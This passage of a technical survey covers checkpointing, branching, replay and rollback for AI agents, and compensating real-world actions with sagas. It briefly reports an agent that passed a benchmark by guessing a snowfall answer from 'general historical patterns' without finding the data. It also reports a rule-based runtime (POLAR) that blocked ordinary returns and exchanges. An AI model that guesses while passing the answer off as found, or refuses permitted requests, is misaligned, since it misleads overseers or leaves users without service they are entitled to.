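If the invoice agent runs on LangGraph and an operator returns it to the checkpoint after step 1, the conversation no longer mentions the ledger line. The line is still in the file, so the agent will probably add it again. Cline can restore the files and the history together, which removes both the line and the mention of it. An E2B snapshot would also bring back a spreadsheet program that had the ledger open, but none of these tools would recover the $500.

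File checkpoints can miss changes made by shell commands. When an agent uses its own editing tool, the runtime knows which file will change, but a command such as "npm install", which downloads software packages, can change thousands of files. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes snapshots of individual files and misses these changes. Cline catches them inside the workspace because it saves every file there after a terminal command, but its rollback doesn't remove anything the command installed elsewhere on the computer.

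When a user rolls back, Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. After a rollback across five turns, the agent's context would still include four turns about changes that no longer exist. By default, Hermes keeps only the last 20 checkpoints of a project.

### Copying files in layers

A project can take up gigabytes, but an agent changes little of it at a time. In Dong and colleagues' tests, an average step changed about 0.005% of the files and 12.2% of the memory. Copy-on-write takes advantage of this by letting two copies share their data until one of them changes it. OverlayFS, a filesystem built into Linux, does this with a stack of layers, of which only the top one is writable. With the invoice agent's ledger, it works as follows:

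1. The bottom layer holds ledger.csv with 40 lines, and the top layer is empty. The filesystem searches from the top down, so a program that opens the ledger gets the version with 40 lines.
2. The agent adds a line. The filesystem copies ledger.csv into the top layer and changes the copy, which programs now find first. If the agent deletes a file, the filesystem puts a marker in the top layer that hides the older version.
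3. To take a checkpoint, the runtime makes the top layer read-only and puts a new, empty layer above it. It doesn't copy any files.
4. To create two branches, the runtime puts a separate empty layer on the same read-only stack for each. Both branches start with 41 lines, and neither can see what the other writes.
5. To roll back, the runtime drops every layer above the checkpoint and adds an empty one.

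A checkpoint therefore takes about as long for a large project as for a small one, but some file operations are slower afterwards. Finding an old file takes longer when the filesystem has more layers to search. In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) found that reads from a 1 MB file took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 with 50. The first change to a large file is also slow because OverlayFS normally copies the whole file, so changing one row of a 2 GB database would copy all 2 GB. Dong and colleagues avoid this by storing the layers on XFS, a filesystem that lets two files share most of their contents, so DeltaBox copies only the 4 KB blocks that the agent changes.

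Linux also fixes the stack of layers when it mounts the filesystem (makes it available to programs). To change the stack, a runtime normally has to unmount the filesystem, which it can't do while a program has a file open there. Dong and colleagues modified OverlayFS so that it can switch to a different stack in 0.19 milliseconds while programs keep running.

### Copying running programs

Copying files doesn't save what programs hold in memory, such as the data loaded in a Python session. Linux can duplicate a running program, or process, with fork(), which also uses copy-on-write. The original and the duplicate share memory, and the operating system copies a page, usually 4 KB, only when one of them writes to it. This makes fork() fast even for a process that uses many gigabytes.

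However, fork() duplicates only the thread that calls it. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program with several threads will often crash or freeze when copied this way, because the duplicate lacks the other threads. fork() also doesn't preserve the relationships between processes, so it can't copy an application made of several programs that communicate with each other.

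CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), an open-source tool, can copy a whole group of processes. It freezes them, writes their memory, threads, open files and process numbers to disk, and later rebuilds them from this record. This is much slower. According to Dong and colleagues, a CRIU checkpoint takes 100 milliseconds to a second, even when it saves only the memory that has changed. Each restored copy also needs its own full set of memory.

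DeltaBox combines the two methods. At each checkpoint, the agent's process calls fork(), and the runtime keeps the duplicate frozen as a template while CRIU writes it to disk in the background. To restore the checkpoint, the runtime forks the template, which takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. If the runtime has deleted the template to free memory, it starts the process from the copy on disk in 9.29 milliseconds and loads the rest of the memory as the process needs it. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds but adds no delay, because it runs while the agent waits for the model's response.

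The fast method works only if the agent's process has a single thread at the checkpoint and no other processes depend on it. Otherwise DeltaBox relies on CRIU alone. Templates use memory. In one test, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints when DeltaBox kept every template. DeltaBox can limit this growth by deleting templates that the agent can no longer return to, or by skipping the full checkpoint after commands that only read files, which accounted for 77% of the checkpoints in that test.

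### Saving everything at the same moment

A checkpoint has to capture the files, the memory of running programs and the agent's conversation at the same point in the run. Suppose the agent has the ledger open in a spreadsheet program when the runtime rolls back from 41 lines to 40. If the runtime restores only the files, the program still has line 41 in memory and will write it back the next time it saves. If the runtime restores only the program, the program has 40 lines in memory, and its next save will delete line 41 from the file. If the runtime restores both but not the conversation, the agent may rely on work that the rollback removed.

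DeltaBox takes checkpoints only between actions, when the agent's process has finished one action and is waiting for its next command. The runtime then duplicates the process and freezes the top file layer before either can change. It makes the checkpoint available for restores only after both operations have succeeded, so a crash partway through can't leave an incomplete checkpoint that looks usable. During a restore, the agent's process receives no commands until the runtime has also switched the files to the checkpointed version.

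The agent's conversation may be stored on a different computer from its sandbox. If a developer uses DeltaBox with LangGraph, for example, DeltaBox saves the sandbox while LangGraph keeps the conversation on the host. The developer then has to record which saved conversation belongs to which sandbox checkpoint. Restoring even a consistent checkpoint can cause faults if the outside world has changed since it was saved.

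Network connections need separate treatment because a runtime controls only one end of them. If it duplicated a connection to a bank, the bank would treat messages from two agents as if they came from one. Huang and colleagues' system, TClone, therefore copies connections between programs inside the sandbox but closes those to outside servers, and each branch has to reconnect. DeltaBox keeps the agent's connection to the model in a separate process that it never copies or restores, so a request to the model can continue during a checkpoint.

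### Shepherd's programming model

DeltaBox and TClone copy an agent much as they would copy any other program. Shepherd (Yu et al.) lets a supervising agent or a developer's code work with the run itself through four kinds of object. A task is a job for an agent, written as a Python function with a description but no body. An effect records one event, such as a model response, a tool call or a file change, with a label for whether it is reversible. A scope is the isolated environment in which a task runs. The trace links the effects into a branching history, like that of the version-control system Git.

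Four operations act on these objects. Emit adds an effect to the trace, and fork starts a new scope from an existing scope's current state. Merge brings a scope's results into its parent, and discard abandons them. To compare paying Northgate at once with paying in instalments, a supervisor could fork the scope after step 2, merge the better plan and discard the other. Yu and colleagues have used these operations to supervise, repair and train agents, and have proved properties of a small model of the design in Lean.

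The released version of Shepherd keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's files, as a proposal that the user can inspect and then accept or discard. If the user's files have changed in the meantime, Shepherd can combine the two sets of changes as long as they affect different files. The software is still an early alpha. The paper's measurements come from an older version that Yu and colleagues preserved separately, so the current release may perform differently.

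#### Speed and cost

Yu and colleagues timed Shepherd on containers, isolated environments that share the host's operating system. They tested images (packaged sets of files) from 42 MB to 5.8 GB on a cloud server with two virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. A fork took 134 to 143 milliseconds. The usual alternative, "docker commit", which saves a container's changed files as a new image, took 658 to 725 milliseconds. Timing ended when a terminal in the copy responded to a test command. Docker's time includes starting a new container, whereas Shepherd switches file layers inside one that is already running. The timed operation didn't include copying the memory of other programs in the container.

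These times depend heavily on where the sandbox runs. In a separate test, the median fork took 72 milliseconds with Docker on the same machine and 163 milliseconds on E2B. The difference is mainly because each request to E2B crosses the network. The cloud provider Modal doesn't allow programs to change file layers, so Shepherd uses Modal's own snapshots, which take 935 milliseconds. On Prime Intellect, another provider, Shepherd resorts to ordinary copying, which took 57 seconds for about 6 GB.

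Forking also makes model calls cheaper. Model providers cache intermediate results for recent prompts and charge less for a new prompt that starts with exactly the same text. Because Shepherd restores the conversation byte for byte, each branch can reuse the cached results up to the fork. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight programming tasks with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. With two or more branches, the cache covered about 95% of the prompt text, and savings averaged around 70%. The provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text but deletes it after five minutes without use, so it would probably charge full price for a branch that waited longer.

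Long runs can also reach Linux's limit of about 60 file layers, which exists because the list of layers has to fit into a single page of memory. Shepherd has to combine old layers when it reaches this limit. A runtime that added a layer after every event would have to combine layers several times in a run of several hundred events. DeltaBox adds a layer only when files have changed, and its stacks never exceeded 15 layers in Dong and colleagues' tests.

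### Copying whole applications and desktops

TimeTravelContainer is for programs that take a long time to start and can't be modified. It builds on gVisor, an open-source program that imitates the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs running on gVisor send their requests to it instead of to the real kernel. gVisor therefore holds all the information about them that a kernel normally would, such as their threads and open files, and TimeTravelContainer can copy it along with the programs' memory and files. This requires no administrator rights and no changes to the host's kernel.

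Guo and colleagues tested forking on Innovus, a commercial program for laying out computer chips. For one chip design, saving a session and loading it into a new copy of Innovus took 86.5 seconds, whereas forking took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. Copy-on-write also saved memory. After several edits each, six copies of the smaller design used 12.2 GB in total, compared with 27.9 GB for six separate sessions. The times don't include running a language model, because the tests repeated fixed sequences of commands.

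Guo and colleagues also report that a single check of a chip layout ran 173 times faster, in 49.3 seconds instead of 8,527, but this excludes the time to prepare the session that they forked. Ten checks took 9,032 seconds with preparation included, so preparation alone took about 8,500 seconds, roughly as long as one check without forking. TimeTravelContainer would therefore save almost nothing on one check, but it cut the time for ten from 23.7 hours to 2.5.

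Huang and colleagues built TClone for agents that operate a graphical desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The software that draws the windows usually runs outside the container, where a checkpoint would miss it. TClone runs it inside, so each branch gets its own windows, cursor and clipboard. To do this, they had to change CRIU and the Linux kernel. On a desktop computer, making 16 copies took about 10 seconds with TClone and more than 50 seconds with standard CRIU.

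BranchFS, by Wang and Zheng, copies only files but runs without administrator rights. When one branch commits, BranchFS applies its changes to the parent and invalidates every other branch. It therefore never has to reconcile conflicting changes, but it can't combine useful work from two branches. Wang and Zheng have designed a Linux operation, branch(), that would handle processes too, but have not built it yet.

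### Which speeds are comparable?

| System | What it copies | Measured time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | Container files (timed operation) | 134–143 ms per fork | Cloud server with 2 virtual processors and 16 GB |
| DeltaBox | The task's files and the agent's processes | 10.83 ms per checkpoint, 1.86 ms per restore | 96-core server; the sandbox had 4 virtual processors and 8 GB |
| TimeTravelContainer | A whole container, with memory | 1.03 s and 3.01 s per fork of a chip-design session | 52-core server with 755 GiB |
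| TClone | A whole graphical desktop, with memory | About 10 s for 16 copies | Desktop computer with an Intel Core i5 and 32 GB |
| BranchFS | Files | 0.29–0.32 ms per branch | Computer with a laptop processor and 8 GB |

The times in this table can't be ranked because the hardware differs and the measurements started and stopped at different points. Wang and Zheng's time for BranchFS, the shortest in the table, covers only the work inside its own process. Yu and colleagues, who developed Shepherd, timed both systems until a terminal responded. Measured that way, creating a branch in BranchFS took about 270 milliseconds, nearly 900 times as long as Wang and Zheng reported and about twice as long as in Shepherd. Guo and colleagues measured until Innovus, which used 5 GB of memory even for the smaller design, answered a query.

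The advertised speedups aren't comparable either, because they use different baselines. TimeTravelContainer's 84x speedup is over reloading a chip-design program, Shepherd's 5x speedup is over `docker commit`, and TClone's speedup of up to 3.4x is over CRIU.

Tests of several systems on the same workload are more informative. Dong and colleagues ran E2B's software on their own server and measured 1,072 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 425 for a restore, roughly 100 and 230 times as long as DeltaBox took. But E2B saves an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, while DeltaBox saves only the agent's processes and the files in the task's repository. A package installed elsewhere in the sandbox would therefore remain after a DeltaBox rollback.

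For many agents, any of these systems would be fast enough. Yu and colleagues timed 17 turns of an agent, which took 5.5 seconds each on average, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. One Shepherd fork per turn would add 2 to 3%. Speed matters more when an agent searches through many solutions and often returns to earlier states. In Dong and colleagues' tests of such a search, saving and restoring state took 39 to 51% of the total time with the other systems and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox.

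## What can be learned by rewinding a run and changing one step?

Suppose the invoice agent pays Northgate's old bank account, and a developer suspects that an outdated note in the agent's memory was the cause. The developer can return the run to the moment before the agent read the note, delete the note, and let the agent continue with a simulated bank. This method, called counterfactual replay, keeps the recorded steps before the change and runs everything after it live. A developer can change the agent's context, one of its decisions or a tool's output.

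*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the method to agents that search for documents. It keeps the logged steps before a search, deletes one of the ten documents the search returned, and reruns the agent from there. It attributes any change in the agent's later behavior to the missing document alone, which is valid only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its original run exactly.

### Why the rest has to run live

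Recorded answers stop being useful as soon as the agent requests something the recording doesn't contain, such as Northgate's account on the supplier's website. This can happen quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a web agent had chosen at its first step and ran the agent again. At the next step, the new run chose the same action as the original in only 28.1% of cases. The pages the two runs had reached shared about half their words.

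The live part also needs an environment that matches the recorded part. During replay, the agent's code receives the answer "one line added", but nothing adds a line to the ledger, so the line is missing if the agent then reads the ledger live. SymTrace's guarantee therefore requires developers to restore outside state. However, Luan and colleagues included every failed run in their experiments, whether or not it depended on such state, so some continuations may have started from a mismatched environment.

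A restored environment can look identical to the original and still behave differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this with simulated tools that sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. After restoring 24 saved states, it compared what followed with the original runs. The runs diverged in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots lacked the random generator's position, and saving it removed every difference. Before this fix, five copies of each state all agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run exposed the problem.

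### Would the run have succeeded anyway?

A failed run may succeed on a second attempt by chance, so one success after a change is weak evidence that the change worked. Successful runs can also fail when repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. *DoVer* (2025), an earlier debugging method, relies on this weak evidence because it edits a message at a suspected step, runs the agent only once from there and compares the result with the original failure.

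A better test compares the changed runs with unchanged reruns from the same point. Suppose the developer restores the invoice run ten times without changing anything, and the agent pays the right account three times. With the note deleted, it pays the right account five times in ten. The success rate rises from 30% to 50%, which sounds like a large improvement.

But suppose the note made no difference. Eight of the 20 runs succeeded, and chance alone decided how many of those eight were among the ten with the note deleted. The probability of five or more is

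P(*X* ≥ 5) = Σₖ₌₅⁸ C(8, *k*) · C(12, 10 − *k*) / C(20, 10) ≈ 0.32

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A useless change would therefore look at least this good about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from roughly −20 to +53 percentage points, so the deletion could even have made things worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 50%, the developer would need about 93 runs of each kind.

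Retrying until something works is even more misleading. If unchanged runs succeed 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If a developer allows each patch three attempts, about two-thirds of the patches that do nothing will appear to fix the bug.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the comparison into a benchmark. Small models work as agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, recalls and damaged stock. When a run fails, a second model reads the whole run and picks one step and one replacement action. The benchmark restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It also does this five times with the agent's own original action, which Canale and Soulis call a paired placebo. The score is the difference between the two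 success rates:

score = (successes with the new action − successes with the original action) / 5

Canale and Soulis selected 78 failures that looked systematic, because the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They then restored each run to just before its first irreversible action and let the agent continue unchanged. In 16 of the 78, the agent succeeded at least twice in five tries, so they dropped those runs. In the remaining 62, the agents recovered by themselves only 3.5% of the time.

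On these 62 runs, the best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51.3 points, although the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. The increase is good evidence that changing a single step can rescue many failed runs. The benchmark strips explanatory text from the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't simply send the agent instructions. However, a successful replacement doesn't have to be at the step where the error began, because a later action may correct an earlier mistake.

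### SymTrace's repair experiment

Luan and colleagues used SymTrace, their replay system, to test whether common repair methods fix the recorded failure or just produce a new run that succeeds by chance. They gave 200 web tasks to agent teams built with AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, three frameworks for running several agents together. Of the 600 resulting runs, 536 failed. For each failed run, human annotators marked the earliest step at which someone could have corrected the error. All the agents used the same DeepSeek model at temperature zero.

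In the first test, the same failure recurred in 67.97% of complete reruns and in 80.78% of runs that SymTrace replayed up to the marked step. SymTrace reproduced the recorded steps exactly every time, but the model and websites could still vary afterwards. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the new one because of a traffic limit. Most replays also held little fixed, since 71% reused only two or three recorded steps. Among replays that reused nine or more, SymTrace's advantage over a complete rerun grew to about 26 percentage points.

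The second test measured repairs. In the most successful method, rules flag steps with visible symptoms, such as a repeated action or an unresolved error, and a language model confirms or rejects each one. SymTrace then replays the run up to the first sufficiently suspicious step and adds an instruction that describes the symptoms.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again, with no guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
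| Start again, after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again, with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step, with a general instruction to re-check | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step, with the same general instruction | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, with specific guidance | 1 | 20.15% |

The 20.15% rate is too far above the others to be sampling luck, and the method came first in all three frameworks. But the method differs from the random-step control in both the choice of step and the guidance, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The experiment also had no paired placebo, which would have continued from the same suspicious step without new instructions, so the share of these repairs that would have happened anyway is unknown.

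A run can also pass even though the repair failed. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agent didn't find the weather records in any run. In a complete rerun, it answered 30% based on what it described as general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

### AgentRewind: the agent decides when to go back

SymTrace uses an outside program to choose the step, while AgentRewind gives the working agent two extra tools to choose it itself. One tool lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, and the other returns the agent to one of them with a note about what went wrong. No stronger model is involved, so any gain must come from the ability to rewind and how the agent uses it.

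Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, their set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. When the agent submits its work, a hidden program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one the work doesn't meet. A run fails after five consecutive submissions fail on the same requirement. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
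|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Allow rewinding of files and context, with a note | 87.8% | 51.2% |
| The same, but leave the files as they are | 43.9% | Not tested |
| The same, but leave the context as it is | 65.9% | Not tested |
| The same, but without the note | 51.2% | Not tested |

Rewinding lost most or all of its benefit when it left out the files, the context or the note. An agent that rewound its files but not its context completed only slightly more tasks than one that never rewound. An agent that rewound its context but not its files did worse than one that never rewound, probably because its memory no longer matched what was on disk. Rewinding without a note also did worse than not rewinding, since the agent could repeat the mistake it had just forgotten.

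One task shows why rewinding can work better than starting again. The agent had to repair a library for astronomy files and catalogue a collection that included six deliberately damaged files, without altering them. The catalogue program ran in the wrong mode and overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. The agent that continued from there recreated the damaged files, but not with their original contents. The agent that started again recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs and failed 26 more attempts. The agent that rewound to just before the catalogue step kept the repairs, got the original files back and completed the task.

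Zhuang and colleagues also ran a paired test from 50 states in which GPT-5.4 had got stuck. Starting from identical copies of each state, the agent recovered in 4 cases when it could only continue and in 15 when it could also rewind. This is close to the comparison that SymTrace's experiment lacked, but the test set no limit on steps or tokens, so the rewinding agent could also do more work.

The advantage was smaller on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established test of command-line work. The agent completed 83.1% with rewinding and 78.7% without, a difference of four tasks. In both experiments, the agent received a reliable signal when its work had failed. Most office work has no such signal, and an agent that doesn't know it has paid the wrong account has no reason to rewind.

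### Shepherd's three experiments

Yu and colleagues used Shepherd to supervise agents, improve their workflows and train them. They present the results as proof that these uses are possible, and don't claim that other systems couldn't match them. In each experiment a capable model also directs the process. None of the three experiments compares the same supervisor, given the same information, with and without the ability to rewind, so they don't isolate the value of rewinding.

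#### Supervising pairs of agents

In CooperBench, two agents each add a feature to the same software, and they pass only if both features work after their changes are merged. Yu and colleagues used 479 pairs of features whose reference solutions conflict. The workers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and the supervisors ran on the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7.

| Arrangement | Pairs passed | Average time |
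|---|---|---|
| Two Haiku agents that can message each other | 28.8% | 19.8 minutes |
| Two Haiku agents with a Sonnet supervisor | 45.3% | 21.2 minutes |
| Two Haiku agents with an Opus supervisor | 54.7% | 24.2 minutes |
| One Haiku agent that adds both features | 57.2% | 28.4 minutes |

The supervisor could send a worker a message, restart its conversation while keeping its files, or roll back its files as well. Opus rolled back files in only 4.6% of pairs, so even if all of those pairs passed because of the rollback, it would explain at most 4.6 of the 25.9 points that Opus added. Sonnet used rollback more often, in 7.9% of pairs, but achieved less. Most of the improvement must have come from other help by a stronger model that could see both workers. Some of that help still relied on branching, because the supervisor could start one worker from a copy of the other's files. The supervised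 workers were faster than a single small agent with no supervisor but scored slightly lower.

#### Improving a workflow

The second experiment optimises a workflow, a program that divides a task among several model calls. GPT-5.4 reads the traces of earlier runs and proposes an edit, along with examples that the edit should fix and others that it must not break. Shepherd saves each subtask's result under a hash of its code and inputs. To test the edit, Shepherd reuses the results the edit can't affect and runs the rest live, usually on four to eight examples. Edits that pass go on to a larger test.

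Yu and colleagues compared Shepherd's method with GEPA and MetaHarness, two other optimisers that used the same models. It scored highest on four of five benchmarks, but often by a small margin. On HoVer, which tests whether a system can find the documents needed to check a claim, it raised the score from 43.7% to 79.4%. MetaHarness reached 77.8% without reusing partial runs, so most of that gain didn't require counterfactual replay. The lead was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 35.2% against 31.2%, but that comparison used the same 25 tasks for tuning and scoring.

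The clearer benefit was that Shepherd's method took 35 to 58% less time than MetaHarness, partly because it reused results and partly because it rejected weak edits after a few examples. GEPA was even faster on four of the five benchmarks, but had lower scores. Replay saves little when an edit changes something every step uses, because the whole run then has to be repeated.

#### Training on branches

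The third experiment trains a model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. A common method, GRPO, runs a task several times and compares each run's reward with the average. Every action in a run receives the same credit, so a good decision early in a failed run counts as bad. Yu and colleagues instead return to one turn in a run and create four more continuations from there. They then compare the five runs that share the same beginning:

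credit for actions after the branch = this run's reward − average reward of the five runs

Differences in reward between runs that branch from the same point depend only on what happened after the branch. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 26.1% before training, 34.2% after ordinary GRPO and 39.4% after training with branches. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super improved less, from 33.8% with GRPO to 37.2% with branches. Both methods generated about the same amount of training text, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. But each score has a reported uncertainty of 3 to 4 points, about as large as the gains over GRPO.

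Claude Opus 4.7 also chose where to branch and wrote the first command of one continuation, so the trained model could learn from a stronger model's actions as well as from the comparison between branches. A version with random branch points and no commands from Opus would show how much the branching itself contributed.

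## Which actions can be undone once they have reached the outside world?

Most of these experiments took place in sandboxes or simulated businesses, where restoring a snapshot undoes everything the agent did. An invoice agent in real use also changes records that the company's snapshots don't cover. Whether the company can undo those changes depends on the kind of action.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

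An action is reversible if the runtime can restore exactly what was there before. It is compensable if a further action can offset it, usually with some loss, and irreversible if neither is possible. The invoice run contains all three kinds.

| Action | Class | Remedy | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a line to ledger.csv | Reversible | Restore the saved file | An accountant has already filed a report based on it |
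| Obtain approval A-17 | Compensable | Withdraw the approval | Someone has already used it |
| Pay Northgate $500 | Compensable | Ask for a refund | The bank hasn't processed the payment yet, or Northgate has gone bankrupt |
| Email a receipt | Irreversible | Send a correction | The mail system can delete unread messages |

The same action can therefore belong to different classes at different times. A company can often cancel a scheduled payment until the bank processes it, but after that it needs the supplier's cooperation to get the money back. The class also depends on the receiving system. Some mail systems let a sender delete an unread message from a colleague's inbox, but not from another company's. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which adds a class for difficult recovery, tested some of its own labels and found an exception involving merges in Git. It also found that restoration worked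 differently across web browsers.

A runtime could refuse every action that it can't undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with rules that a person writes for each tool. A rule can name an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, or a compensation that loses something. It can also declare the tool irreversible. For a compensation, the score is

score = confidence in the rule × (1 − loss)

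and the runtime blocks any call that scores below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the Northgate payment scores 0.855 and goes ahead. The receipt scores zero, so POLAR would block it, even though a mistaken payment would do far more damage than a mistaken receipt.

Kang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six models in three industries. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In retail, POLAR often blocked ordinary requests such as returns and exchanges. It did better with airline bookings, possibly only because it refused more. In a separate test on one model, the full rules raised the score by 0.080. The airline rules contained no exact inverses, so a version that accepted only exact inverses blocked nearly every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087.

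*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a less drastic rule, which requires explicit authorisation for any action that nothing can offset. The company could then authorise receipts in general and still require a manager to approve unusual messages.

### Sagas

In a saga, as Garcia-Molina and Salem designed it, the developer divides a long piece of work into steps T₁ to Tₙ and gives each step Tᵢ a compensation Cᵢ. If every step succeeds, the saga is simply T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. If step *j* fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

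T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Each step is a small transaction that takes effect completely or not at all, so the failed step itself needs no compensation. Suppose the invoice run fails at step 4:

1. T₁ reads the invoice. It changes nothing, so C₁ is empty.
2. T₂ adds the ledger line. Its compensation, C₂, deletes that line.
3. T₃ obtains approval A-17. C₃ withdraws it.
4. T₄ asks the bank to pay $500, and the bank rejects the request because Northgate has closed its account.
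5. The runtime runs C₃, so nobody can use A-17 for another payment.
6. The runtime runs C₂, and the ledger line disappears.

The order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the runtime deleted the ledger line first and then crashed, A-17 would still authorise a payment that was no longer in the ledger.

Other users can also see a saga's unfinished work. The ledger line is visible from step 2 until C₂ deletes it. If a colleague runs an expense report in that time, it will include $500 that the company never spent, and C₂ can't correct the report.

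A lost reply from the bank at step 4 is harder to handle. The runtime should first ask the bank about key K-1, because only a completed payment needs a refund. In *UndoBench* (2026), simply retrying after an ambiguous failure duplicated an outside change in 315 of 480 trials with a Gemini model and 246 of 480 with a GLM model. Even with idempotency keys, the agents recovered in only about a third of the trials scored.

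If step 5 fails because the email bounces, a strict saga would require asking Northgate to return the $500 because a receipt didn't arrive. Retrying the email until it goes through makes more sense. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed for forward recovery, which continues from a saved point instead of undoing the work. Developers can make recovery easier by putting the steps most likely to fail first and those hardest to undo last.

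### Why a compensation is not an inverse

An exact inverse *U* of an action *T* restores the state *s* that existed before the action, so *U*(*T*(*s*)) = *s*. A compensation only has to produce a state that the business can accept, and it may fail to do so.

A compensating action can fail, for example if Northgate refuses the refund. The saga then stops partway through its cleanup, and a person has to finish it. Compensation can also cost money. In the travel-booking example in *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), cancelling a flight incurs the airline's fee. If the fee were $200, an agent with a $5,000 budget would have $4,800 left for its second attempt and might no longer be able to afford the original plan.

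The agent may also lack permission to compensate for an action. A company might let an agent pay approved invoices but not withdraw a manager's approval or negotiate with a supplier. If so, the runtime needs to determine before the payment that a person will have to handle any refund.

Finally, undoing one change can destroy another. Suppose the ledger has 40 lines, the agent adds line 41, and a colleague then adds three more. Restoring the saved 40-line file would also delete the colleague's lines. Compensating by deleting only line 41 would keep them, so it is the better choice here, although it doesn't return the file to any earlier state.

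### Who writes the compensation?

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found only 27 that exposed any rollback mechanism. That count includes systems that correct the agent's own memory, compensate for a half-finished workflow, or undo effects such as payments. The paper concludes that the last kind is even rarer.

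In a conventional saga, a developer knows the steps in advance and writes a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so either somebody has to write a compensation for every tool it might use, or the model has to work one out.

#### SagaLLM

SagaLLM relies mostly on the model. It first drafts a plan, which the user can revise and approve, and then turns the plan into a saga. For a trip to Germany, the saga has five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. The system records what the agent did and why, and which steps depend on others. If the flight booking fails, it can use these records to find the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense, then cancel and replan only those.

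Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems in March 2025. In one, a traffic accident at 1:00 pm tripled journey times to and from an airport. DeepSeek R1 on its own planned for a driver to set off for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM's permanent log of completed actions prevents this kind of mistake. But the tests provide little evidence about compensation in the outside world, because they are case studies without success rates and rearranging a schedule is much easier than getting a refund.

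#### Robust Agent Compensation

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) moves recovery out of the model's main reasoning and into the runtime. RAC logs every tool call. When one fails, it retries if the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it compensates for all completed calls in reverse order and adds a report to the agent's context.

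RAC looks for compensations in three places:

1. The developer's settings for the agent, which might pair "book flight" with "cancel flight".
2. The tool provider's own description of the tool. RAC adds a field for this to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.
3. A language model, which picks a compensating tool and works out its inputs, such as the booking reference.

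The tool provider is often best placed to write the compensation, since it knows its own cancellation rules and has to write it only once for all customers. However, Perera and colleagues mostly used the third option in their experiments.

In the most direct test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but a fault always blocked the third booking. The agent passed only if it cancelled the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC passed two runs out of three, SagaLLM passed one and an ordinary LangGraph agent passed none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three systems failed every run. Three runs each are too few to rank the systems, but the results show that a more capable model doesn't guarantee a clean rollback.

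In a factory-scheduling problem with permanent machine failures, RAC passed all three runs and SagaLLM passed two. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM's planning, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it failed. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the version its developers used might have behaved differently.

Neither paper measures how often a model chooses the right compensation. The nearest evidence is a comparison between RAC with model-written compensations and RAC with hand-written ones. Both passed nearly every run on seven planning problems, but the model-written version made no compensations on most of them. The comparison also didn't include the three-flight test, so it can't show how often a model chooses correctly.

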